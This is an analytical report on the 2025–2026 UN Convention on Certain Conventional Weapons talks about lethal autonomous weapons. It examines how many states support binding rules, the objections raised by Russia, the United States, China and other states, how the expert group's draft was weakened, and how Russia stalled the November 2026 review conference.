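Of the four figures, only the 130 is based entirely on support for binding rules, but it is the least specific about what those rules should be. Automated Decision Research describes it as the number of states that have expressed "general support" since its monitoring began. One government may want a ban on weapons that target people, while another may want a short protocol that repeats existing law. The count also includes states outside the CCW, which have no part in the convention's decisions.

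This count also adds up statements made over many years, so if a state later retreats from its position, the count reflects the change late or not at all. Argentina was one of 14 states that proposed a draft protocol on autonomous weapons in 2023. It voted for the Assembly's resolution in 2024, then abstained in 2025 on a text that only looked ahead to future negotiations.

Statements by groups pose a similar problem. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, submitted a paper to the review conference urging the parties to pursue a binding instrument without delay. Its members include India, which voted against the 2023 resolution, and Iran, which abstained on all three resolutions from 2023 to 2025. Members of a bloc sometimes accept a common position without intending to act on it, so counts that include these statements will be somewhat too high.

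An advocacy group has an interest in reporting a high count, but the monitoring team publishes its findings state by state, so a government can dispute its entry.

### The 70 parties ready to negotiate

This count is the most useful for judging what could happen inside the CCW, because it measures how many states are ready to begin work on a particular text and separates parties from other states. Brazil read out the first joint statement in September 2025 on behalf of 42 countries, and the total reached 46 by the end of that year. Another 26 countries declared their support at the expert group's session in March 2026, some through a statement by the African Group. Four more signed an updated version of Brazil's statement at the final session, which brought the total to 76.

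The 70 parties among them are five more than a simple majority requires. They include countries with large arms industries, such as France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, as well as Pakistan. Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) observed that the group, which was smaller a year earlier, contained both states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons and states likely to suffer most from them. Rules supported by such a mix of states would restrain at least some of the armies able to build these weapons.

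The 76 states may not all want a treaty based on the final text. The statements call for negotiations on "an instrument", and Automated Decision Research acknowledges that some of the 76 have not explicitly supported a legal one. The states were also endorsing drafts under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, the first day of the final session. The expert group then weakened the text before adopting its report on 4 September. Governments that considered the August draft a good basis for a treaty may think less of the September version, though a few may prefer it.

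Support is also lower among the delegations that speak most often. In March 2026 Automated Decision Research identified the 26 countries that spoke at least five times. Of these, 13 supported a legal instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position. Russia spoke most often, and the United States was fourth. A chair who judged opinion from the debate alone could easily have concluded that it was evenly split.

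### The 98 at the review conference

The most recent count, 98 states, concerns a binding protocol rather than an unspecified instrument. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports that it comes from a gathering of more than 120 states, so roughly four in five of those present were at least willing to consider binding rules. The ICRC also described an overwhelming majority in favour of negotiations and called it a strong signal, 日本時事新聞 reported.

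But the figure combines states that have decided to support a protocol with states that are only open to one, and the two groups may vote differently. States in the second group may be waiting to see the text or what their allies do, and may lose interest if the major military powers stay away. Reuters reported that around 100 nations "backed the move", which omits this distinction and makes the majority sound firmer than it was.

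### How large the majority is

The October vote allows a rough check on these numbers. Even if all 67 or so UN members outside the CCW voted for the resolution, at least 96 of the 163 yes votes came from parties to the convention. That means about three quarters of the parties were prepared to ask for negotiations on some kind of instrument. By the same calculation, the 130 supporters of a binding instrument include at least 63 or so parties, just short of a majority. The true number is very probably higher, since the 130 are unlikely to include every state outside the convention, but the total alone is not enough to confirm this.

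A majority of the CCW's parties therefore wants negotiations. At least 70 had said so by September 2026, and about 96 or more voted for them in October. Most parties also appear willing to consider a binding result, provided that nearly all of the 98 were parties and not observers. How many would vote for a binding protocol is less certain, because no count has measured that.

The opposition is small by any of these measures. Four of the five states that voted against the October resolution belong to the CCW; North Korea never joined. Any one of the four could still block a mandate in Geneva.

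The uncertainty about binding rules would matter most under Rosert's two-thirds threshold of 86 parties. The 70 that were ready to negotiate fall 16 short. The 98 would exceed the threshold by 12 if all were parties, so the result would depend on how many of the states that were only open to a protocol voted for one.

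## Why some states refuse binding rules

Almost every government in the CCW accepts that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people must keep control of them. Those that resist a protocol do not want a treaty to specify what such control requires. Many of them set out their positions at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, a few days after the expert group adopted its report. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a cautious debate in which only Russia argued openly against new restrictions.

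### Russia

Russia's delegate said that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions or prohibitions. The delegate also said that autonomous weapons had large advantages and could reduce harm in war. Russia agrees that people must control these weapons but wants each state to choose how, which would make it hard to find a state in breach of that duty.

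On the first day of the meeting, Russia complained that some countries and campaigners use humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify bans on weapons, according to the United Nations transcript. Creutz quotes Russia's earlier explanation of its vote against the 2024 UN resolution, in which Russia opposed "any artificial prohibitions" on developing and using autonomous weapons.

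Creutz believes that Russia rejects non-binding rules as well as binding ones. Russia's conduct in 2026 was slightly more flexible than this suggests. In September it let the expert group adopt a set of elements that calls for control and human judgment, and it welcomed the result. But Løvold reports that in November it refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", even in a text that left the legal status open. Russia therefore seems willing to accept shared principles but unwilling to join a process meant to end in limits.

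Russia also insists that the discussion stay in the CCW. Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, affirmed Russia's "unwavering commitment" to the convention, and in September 2026 its delegate called talks in any other forum counterproductive. Russia gives up little by this commitment, since it has a veto in the CCW. Creutz adds that Russia is also motivated by status and wants an equal part in such debates as a great power.

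At the same September meeting, Russia made much the same argument against new rules on using explosive weapons in towns and cities. It called existing law sufficient and saw no need even for separate expert work. Russia therefore seems to object to new weapons law in general more than to anything particular about autonomy.

### The United States

In September, the American delegation praised the expert group's report and did not reject a treaty. It listed the remaining work, including explaining how existing law applies and deciding when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In March, however, Al-Monitor (2026) had carried a Reuters report that the United States, Russia and others opposed new binding instruments because they considered existing law sufficient.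 In November, the United States requested five more years of talks on optional guidelines, which was consistent with both positions.

The United States prefers rules it can write and change itself. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, governs autonomy in American weapons, and in a political declaration the same year the United States invited other governments to make similar commitments. A later administration can rewrite or abandon either document.

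Recent US policy has moved further from outside limits. Creutz describes a January 2026 strategy to build an "AI-first" force and remove bureaucratic obstacles. A month later the Pentagon ended its cooperation with Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let it use the company's technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Creutz takes this as a sign of resistance to binding limits. The evidence is indirect because the dispute was over a supplier's terms, not a treaty, but the government did reject a restriction it had not set itself. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *UN talks fail to agree rules for ‘killer robots’* that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

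The United States also makes a humanitarian case for the technology. In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, it argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise and reduce civilian casualties.

### Israel and India

Israel said little in September. Its delegate called the expert group's report a milestone, stressed that the report did not prejudge the legal nature of the elements, and offered to continue "the constructive discussion". Creutz nevertheless lists Israel, the United States and Russia as leading supporters of the view that no new binding rules are needed. Israel abstained on the UN resolution of December 2024 but voted against the draft of October 2026.

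It is less clear how active Israel was in November. Stanciuc, summarising Politico, reports that two EU diplomats named it among six states, besides Russia, that resisted binding rules. Other accounts leave it out. Løvold blames Russia and the United States, as do the activists in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Israeli newspaper The Jerusalem Post also named only those two on the eve of the talks, in *Russia, United States expected to oppose placing limits on autonomous weapons*. Israel probably shared the objections but left others to press them. Under the consensus rule, it did not need to do more while Russia was objecting.

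India called the agreed elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation" and wanted the expert group to have enough time to continue deliberating, but it did not ask for negotiations. Its delegate warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research and peaceful uses, and said that states live in "different security realities". India also opposed any parallel process that might produce a second set of rules.

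Whether the worry about research is justified depends on a protocol's wording. The protocol on blinding lasers bans the use and transfer of those weapons but not research. A similar protocol on autonomous weapons would not restrict civilian AI, though a ban on transfers could still affect countries that buy or sell arms.

### China's conditional support

China told the September meeting that it supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW. It wanted the parties to agree on the next mandate by consensus. According to Creutz, China favours a binding treaty once "conditions are mature", which requires states to agree on what the weapons are and which of them the rules should cover.

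China's own answer, in a working paper of July 2022, separates acceptable from unacceptable autonomous weapons. It lists five features of the unacceptable kind:

- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No person intervenes or has control at any stage of its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expect.

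If a weapon must have all five features, China's proposed ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to buy. A commander has little use for a machine that kills indiscriminately and cannot be stopped, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. An autonomous weapon with an off switch would fall outside the ban even if it sought out and attacked people. China would allow other autonomous weapons as long as they remained under human control.

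Such a treaty would put little pressure on China's own programmes. Creutz mentions a robot dog carrying a machine gun, which China presented in 2024, and the Jiutian, a large drone that releases swarms of smaller ones and first flew successfully in December 2025. In Creutz's view, China's statements and votes let it appear responsible while it invests heavily in these weapons.

Even so, China does not seem to have blocked a protocol in November. *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting, lists China among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to consider one. Because Russia was already objecting, China never had to decide whether to accept a particular treaty text.

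### Britain, France and Germany

Press accounts of the November conference conflict on the positions of Britain, France and Germany. Bot Mutiny's summary says all three resisted binding rules and advocated a non-binding agreement. Stanciuc also reports that Britain resisted binding rules, but says France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

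The governments' own statements fit Stanciuc's account better. France and Germany joined the September 2025 statement that the rolling text was ready for negotiations, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A year later, on the first day of the preparatory meeting, France asked for a mandate "to discuss a future instrument". The next day it said this could be a mandate to negotiate, but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus. Germany spoke of deepening work on "a meaningful instrument" and mentioned neither negotiations nor a treaty.

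France and Germany were thus open to negotiations but would not commit in advance to a binding result. States can support a hybrid text without trying to avoid obligations. Norway and Switzerland also accepted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts in September, but both said they were aiming for a legally binding instrument, which France and Germany did not say.

Britain was more reluctant. It did not join the 2025 statement although, as Article 36 points out, it repeatedly calls the CCW its preferred forum. In a working paper that year, the United Kingdom (2025) described the expert group's discussions as "constructive and detailed". In September 2026 its delegate wanted a new mandate that would build on the group's results and "preserve the consensus", but did not say whether the group should negotiate. Britain could therefore still change its position, but the reports that it resisted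 a binding commitment are credible.

### Japan, South Korea and Türkiye

Both press accounts also name these three countries as resisting binding rules. Japan told the September meeting that the parties should continue their discussions in the CCW, where the "major players" take part, and work towards rules that can win consensus. It wanted a balance between humanitarian and security concerns. South Korea, which Creutz describes as a heavy investor in autonomous weapons, also wanted all major states in the process and warned against splitting the work between forums. Neither country asked for negotiations. Because both insist on the major powers' participation, their support for any rules depends largely on decisions in Washington, Moscow and Beijing.

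Türkiye did not speak in the September debate on autonomous weapons, so the evidence for its 2026 position comes mainly from the two press accounts. It has an industrial interest in the matter. Creutz lists the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which allegedly hunted down fighters in Libya in 2020, among the cases that UN reports usually cite. It is still unclear whether the drone chose its own targets.

### Does existing law already cover these weapons?

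Russia argues that autonomous weapons need no rules of their own because humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. Several other military powers take a similar view. This reasoning is incomplete because governments disagree about what the existing rules require of a person who launches a weapon without knowing exactly what it will strike.

States do not agree on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. A crew might check an area for civilians and then release a munition that can search it for six hours. The law requires feasible precautions, but it does not specify when the crew's information becomes too old to rely on. Military lawyers in two countries could disagree about this in good faith. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The ICRC said the expert group's report restated general principles without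 giving developers and users the specific guidance they need.

The United States partly concedes the point, since it wants several more years to clarify how existing law applies. It can reply that non-binding guidance would be enough. Guidance could answer the crew's question, but only a protocol would oblige the states that joined it to follow the answer. The parties adopted such a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, although the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

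### Must definitions come first?

A government cannot know what it is giving up until it knows which weapons a treaty covers. This is a practical concern for states that already have automatic missile defences. China will not support a treaty unless states agree on its scope, and Singapore told the September meeting that states still had critical differences in how they understood the technology. Singapore called a binding instrument the "gold standard", but only if states did not conclude it prematurely.

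The condition was closer to being met in September 2026 than ever before. The expert group agreed on a working characterisation, or general description, of the weapons, which the United States said had "long eluded us". It is not yet a treaty definition. The group's chair added an interpretive declaration to explain the characterisation, and Colombia and Ireland wanted future work to take the declaration into account.

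Norway argued that the parties could settle the remaining questions during negotiations, with meetings of experts where necessary, as they had provided for when negotiating the protocol on explosive remnants of war. Drafters can also write rules about people instead of machines, for example by stating what a commander must know before launching a weapon. Such rules still need a definition of the weapons they cover, but its technical details matter less. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) praised the draft for its emphasis on the human role.

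Waiting also carries risks. The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters in March that technology would overtake states if they delayed, Al-Monitor reported. Governments would then be negotiating about weapons they had already bought, as they did with mines in 1995. There is a strong case for defining the weapons before a treaty takes effect, but it is a much weaker reason not to begin drafting.

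### Would only the law-abiding be bound?

Japan, South Korea and Singapore all stress that the states that build these weapons need to take part in any rules. Singapore doubted that a treaty without them could be considered effective. An army that accepted limits might also be at a disadvantage against one that had not.

The CCW already addresses this second problem. Under Article 7, a protocol applies between the states that have accepted it. A party at war with a state outside the protocol need not follow its restrictions against that enemy, unless the enemy also accepts and applies them. The general law of armed conflict still protects civilians in either case.

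This does not remove the disadvantage entirely, because an army that has bought and trained with weapons that comply with the rules cannot quickly switch to others when a war begins. But a treaty outside the CCW might lack the exception. The 1997 landmine ban, for example, applies in all circumstances. A government that worries about being bound when its enemy is not therefore has a reason to prefer a CCW protocol to a separate treaty, yet refusing the protocol makes a separate treaty more likely.

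An enemy could also join the treaty and then cheat. It would be hard to prove from a drone's wreckage whether a person or software had chosen the target, because the same airframe can work either way. Treaty supporters have no complete answer to this, but the problem affects the non-binding rules that objectors propose just as much.

### Can autonomy reduce civilian harm?

Soldiers make mistakes when they are tired or afraid, and some kill out of anger. Machines do not get tired, afraid or angry. Creutz notes that some governments and commentators believe machines could follow humanitarian law better than people do, and Russia and the United States expect autonomous weapons to reduce harm to civilians.

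The American working paper of 2018 gives as examples munitions that destroy or disable themselves, software that alerts commanders when civilians are present, and better estimates of a strike's effects. These uses could save lives, but none requires a weapon to select its own target. The paper also argues for automating target selection, but the evidence for that would have to come from tests in realistic battlefield conditions.

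In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard, a researcher at SIPRI, doubts that the technology by itself will be able to tell civilians from soldiers on a complex battlefield. More accurate aim would not solve this problem, because a missile can hit exactly the vehicle it was aimed at and still kill a family if the software has mistaken their car for a military one.

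The humanitarian argument is strong against a ban on all autonomy, but the two-tier approach would allow weapons that people can understand, predict and control. If the weapons are as precise as their supporters expect, most of those limits should be easy to accept. States that rely on this argument have good reason to support requirements for reliability and predictability. Brazil, Norway and Ireland regretted that the September report had left those requirements out.

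### What about armies already at war?

In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their operators. Blanchard explains that an autonomous weapon can keep operating without a constant link, make up for a shortage of troops and be cheap enough to lose. A government that fears defeat may see any restriction on such a weapon as a threat to its survival. If it had joined a protocol, it could not free itself from the rules during the war.

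How much a treaty would restrict depends on which task the software takes over. If an operator picks out a tank and the drone then loses its signal, software can still guide the drone to the tank. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes such guidance, so its proposed rules would permit one of the most useful responses to jamming. They would prohibit drones that search for soldiers and attack them without further instruction, which could be a significant loss for an army short of infantry.

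Experts disagree about how common autonomous weapons are in the war in Ukraine. Blanchard writes that they cause casualties there daily, while Creutz considers it unclear whether fully autonomous weapons have killed anyone on a battlefield. They may be using different definitions. Bot Mutiny's summary lists Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one, which weakens the case of those who cite Ukraine's needs as a reason to refuse a treaty.

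### What Trump and Xi said about human control

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met during the week of the review conference. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the United States said they had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but it remained reluctant to agree to a binding treaty.

The two governments described the talks differently. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, reports that no written statement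 released after the talks contained this agreement.

Even a written version of Bessent's formula would have settled little in Geneva. A person has to activate each autonomous weapon, so a human is always involved in some sense. The person who launches a loitering munition makes a military decision, even though the munition later selects the target. To restrict such weapons, the leaders would have had to specify what that person must know at launch and whether they must be able to call off the attack.

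Both countries, like Russia, had already accepted the general principle in September by letting the expert group adopt its report. A protocol would have required them to agree on what human control means in practice and to let other states hold them to it. Neither government reported any such commitment from the summit. The United States could therefore endorse human control and oppose a treaty in the same week without contradicting itself, and China did not need to drop its conditions.

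## How the draft rules were weakened in the expert group

States that opposed a treaty could use their veto in the expert group, before the review conference. The group's 2023 mandate required it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", so any party could block a single phrase as well as the whole report. The mandate also covered "other possible measures", which allowed governments that wanted only guidelines to work towards those.

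### The chair's method

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, compiled the first rolling text from states' proposals and presented it at the group's second session in 2024. The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, and he issued new versions as the discussion progressed. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six versions between November 2024 and September 2025, some covering only one or two parts of the text.

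In den Bosch also consulted delegations informally. During the March 2026 session, he did so on two evenings without civil society present, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Campaigners who attended the formal meetings could not hear what each delegation asked for on those evenings.

UN drafters put square brackets around words that at least one delegation has not accepted. The brackets mark words that may be removed, but a page full of them is a poor basis for agreement, and in den Bosch used very few. The draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* by the expert group (GGE on LAWS, 2025), has one bracketed phrase, which confines the description of the weapons to the CCW. Elsewhere he offered compromise wording. But the draft opened with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so delegations could reopen any clause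 in the last week, bracketed or not. In January 2026 he urged them to stop raising new ideas and objections, as Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, but he had no way to make them stop.

### What the December draft contained

The draft followed the two-tier approach. It banned the use of autonomous weapons that are already unlawful because they are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also banned the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, and barred states from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully.

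For the weapons that remained legal, the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed five ways to ensure it:

- People in a responsible chain of command assess the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations".
- Users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes.
- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention.
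- Users can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys or neutralises itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

These measures come close to the limits that the ICRC proposes, but the draft said only that states "should" take them. It did not ban weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch asked for such a ban in its statement to the group on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but was willing to leave it to later negotiations.

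The rest of the draft dealt with development and accountability, and it kept responsibility with people throughout. States should review each weapon's legality, repeat the review after significant modifications, and test the weapon in realistic simulations. They should also guard against "unintended bias", for example in the data used to train the software, and against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

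### The last week of talks

In den Bosch revised the text in June and circulated a draft report on 7 July. The last session opened on 31 August, and he handed out another revision on 3 September. According to that day's automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations would not accept "shall" in the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because it is treaty language. In den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have, so he cut the paragraph and left the subject to future negotiations.

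Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the cut. But the paragraph had also let states keep a few of the forbidden weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. According to Acheson, some observers had called this a loophole in January, and one had wanted the paragraph removed.

Most delegations that spoke on Thursday could accept the revision. South Korea thought the group had reached its goal. Switzerland called the text a "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward, and Brazil said further dilution would be "untenable". Belgium, which in March had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", said "the only way to build from here is up". Russia still wanted "further fine-tuning". The United States said the main work left was to state the law accurately, which it called "really a technical exercise".

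In den Bosch then moved four paragraphs, including those on the human role, to an informal meeting that evening. Late on Friday, the last scheduled day, the group still had not agreed on a report. According to the United Nations transcript, he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially remaining on the same day, and called delegations back for 7.30 p.m. Human Rights Watch reported that the talks ended in the early hours of Saturday, but the group's report is dated Friday.

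### What changed

The table compares the December draft with the report. The right-hand column is based on the report's description of the weapons, a statement Türkiye made late on Friday, and what delegations told the preparatory meeting a week later.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology | A combination "operating together" |
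| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Uncontrollable effects | No use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | No such ban, according to Brazil |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" from both if a weapon cannot be used lawfully | Removed on 3 September |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed, according to Panama and Cuba |
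| Bias | Measures against "unintended bias" and automation bias | Weaker than Mexico wanted |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must", each under its own obligations (Friday's text) |
| Modified weapons | States should review significant changes | Left for later work, according to France |
| Changes by the weapon itself | No significant change to its mission without a human | Left for later work, according to France |

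After the change to the human role, "human" no longer describes "control", so a government could argue that limits written into the software are a form of control. Human Rights Watch had asked on 1 September for "human" to apply to both nouns. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase does not require "constant direct human control" during every phase of a weapon's use. The December wording did not require that either, so the practical loss depends on how much weight a later treaty would give the phrase.

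The report also lacks requirements that weapons be reliable and predictable and that their use be traceable. Predictability matters because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot judge whether an attack would harm too many civilians. Traceability lets investigators work out afterwards why a weapon struck a particular target. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that these requirements had appeared in every earlier version of the rolling text, but the December draft did not contain them. Observers complained about their absence in January, and the requirements were back by the last session. In United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), the transcript for 2 September, Mexico welcomed the "introduction" of predictability, explainability and traceability. The group therefore removed requirements that had already been dropped once and restored.

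Some changes strengthened the draft. Observers had complained in January that legal reviews were only a recommendation, and by Friday the text used "must". The description of the weapons may also have become wider. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, that components "operating together" could include a loose network of sensors and software that feeds data to several weapons. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not itself a weapon. In den Bosch maintained that the old and new wording meant the same thing.

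He also recorded on Friday that the description depends on what a system "is capable of". The group had considered basing it on what the system was designed for, but did not. A government therefore cannot exclude a weapon from the description by saying it was built for something else. The new wording also refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", but in den Bosch reads this as covering a weapon that can kill even when its user sends it only against objects.

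### Who asked for the deletions

The fullest account is The Washington Post's report of 26 September, which cited documents it had seen and three people familiar with the talks. According to NV's summary, *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), American and Russian diplomats "hammered away at the document" for about 15 hours in a closed session. They removed the requirements that weapons be predictable and reliable, the clause on ethics, and a provision that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller teams could not keep up. One source described the session as death by a thousand paper cuts, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language article *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026).

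On 4 September, before the group had finished, Le Poidevin of Reuters also cited two diplomatic sources who said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries supported. The delegations' complaints confirm that the language on predictability, reliability and ethics had been removed. Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes "at last minute", but did not name them. The State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not answer the Post's questions.

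The provision on verifying targets is harder to confirm. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) says it required humans to review targets selected by AI. The December draft had no such rule. It called for a person to assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and Human Rights Watch described the corresponding paragraph in similar terms on 1 September. If a person had to approve each target before a strike, the weapon would no longer be autonomous. The Post may have seen a later proposal or overstated the older clause.

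None of these accounts shows which of the two countries sought which deletions. Only the change to the wording on control is clearly linked to one of them. Varella reports that in March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations resisted, and "control and human judgment" looks like a compromise. Russia's general opposition to new restrictions is well documented, but no published account ties a particular deletion to Russia alone.

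Some of the changes came before those 15 hours. In den Bosch had already cut the paragraph on manufacture by Thursday morning, and Human Rights Watch's appeal suggests that the draft no longer paired "human" with "control" by Tuesday. The limit on weapons that change their own missions probably disappeared at the end. Türkiye was still commenting on that clause late on Friday, and a week later France listed the subject among those missing from the report.

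The American argument about accuracy has some merit. The rule against attacks whose effects cannot be limited appears in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that neither the United States nor Türkiye has joined. A text presenting the rule as binding on everyone would have settled a point they dispute, though Brazil considers the rule part of existing law. But the American argument does not explain why the clause on ethics was removed, since that clause was only a recommendation and created no legal duty.

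### Why the majority accepted the weaker text

The states that wanted stronger rules had the same formal veto as the United States and Russia, and on Thursday several hinted that they might use it to block the report. But blocking it would have harmed their aims far more than their opponents'. The mandate was expiring, and without a report the review conference would have had no agreed elements from which to begin negotiations, an outcome that governments opposed to a treaty could accept.

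States also accepted the text more easily because it was not a treaty. Portugal and France made this point on Thursday, and France expected later work to refine the text. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the concessions were "not a loss" and that the work would continue. Cuba, one of the harshest critics, still called the weakened text "a sufficient foundation". Mexico drew some encouragement from the gaps because the arguments over them had shown which subjects needed regulation. Germany had wanted more too, but thought the result excellent given "the many ways this process could have been derailed".

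States could instead have taken an earlier draft to the review conference as their own proposal, and more than 70 had already said they were ready to negotiate on the rolling text. But the draft would have gone there without American or Russian agreement, and the conference needed both countries' agreement to adopt anything.

Human Rights Watch had warned on 1 September that anything weaker than the draft then under discussion would undo years of progress. Six days later it called the report watered down but said it had "left the door open" for November. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, was more critical, calling it "a real shame" that states had diluted three years of work "in the last hours", according to *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*, a Reuters story carried by Asharq Al-Awsat.

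### What the report still contains

An AFP story written before the text was public, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Arab News, 2026), described the agreement as "a first step toward talks on a possible international treaty". The description is fair in that the group had never before agreed on a set of elements for an instrument, but its report did not commit anyone to treaty talks. The report recommended that the review conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Türkiye agreed to join the consensus but insisted that the work should not "constitute the basis for a legally binding instrument".

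The report lost much of the language that would have constrained a commander or a weapons developer, as critics say, but "gutted" overstates the loss. According to in den Bosch's summary for the preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations transcript, the elements still range from a description of the weapons to accountability. They require control and human judgment, with measures to put it into practice, and include steps to reduce risk during a weapon's life, so that people can understand its use and likely effects.

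France and Spain said the two-tier structure had survived, but Cuba complained that the text did not reflect it properly. France also listed subjects for further expert work, including weapons testing and how accountability should work in practice.

The talks planned for 2027 and 2028 are to build on these elements, under a November mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold reports. Supporters of stricter rules will need every party's consent to restore anything they gave up in September, and their opponents can also reopen the parts that remain. The group took years to agree on a description of the weapons, but Türkiye pointed out before the adoption that even this description is "without prejudice to future understandings".

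## The November 2026 conference, from a proposed treaty to an open-ended instrument

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026 under Julien Thöni, Switzerland's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament. The parties had five days to decide what should follow the expert group's report. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the parties settled on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument and postponed deciding whether it should be binding.

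### Russia's conditions on observers

The first dispute was about who could speak and when. Observers at CCW meetings include organisations such as the EU and the ICRC, campaign groups, and states that have not joined the convention. By long-standing practice, they may speak. The EU has attended as an observer since the first review conference in 1995. Løvold writes that in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine.

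On 12 and 13 November, at the annual meetings on explosive remnants of war and on mines, Russia attached conditions to its consent to the agenda, the rules of procedure and the organisation of work. Observers could speak only in one segment at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this condition, the meeting would have to stop the whole segment. Russia's representative said that the EU had "continued to abuse its status as an observer".

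Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council, called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other EU members argued that letting one delegation end the segment would "upend the powers" of the president, who normally runs the debate. The condition would also have affected observers who never mentioned Ukraine, since one remark by the EU could have kept the ICRC from speaking. Britain also objected to the timing, because making observers speak last suggested that they had "nothing to add". The United States and Panama objected to the conditions too, so Russia could not count on American support in this dispute.

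Both meetings ended without an agenda. A year earlier, in November 2025, the conference on explosive remnants had adopted its agenda at its first plenary meeting, according to UNODA (2025).

Restricting the EU would not have kept the war in Ukraine out of the discussion, because all 27 EU members are themselves parties and could have made the same criticism. Russia stood to reduce the EU's standing and, through the complaint procedure, gain some control over what observers said.

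It is harder to establish whether Russia also wanted to use up time. Diplomats in the talks told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately filibustering and not working in good faith, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. But Russia had made similar demands since 2024, and the two meetings it stalled the week before were not about autonomous weapons. Its complaint about observers was probably more than a pretext, even if the delay was convenient.

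### A conference without an agenda

Diplomats failed to find a compromise over the weekend. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda at the opening session, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Russia had complained about observers in September without formally objecting, but this time it objected. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference and worked in informal meetings instead.

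On the eve of the conference, Løvold warned that the parties could in theory reach Friday without discussing any question of substance. The dispute seems to have taken up only about one day in five. On Tuesday Pakistan was already telling delegates that they faced "one defining decision that makes or breaks the credibility of this convention", and on Wednesday Brazil's delegate argued that autonomous weapons "are already in use and being further developed". The lost time still mattered, because the talks later overran by almost eleven hours and delegates settled the most important words in the middle of the night.

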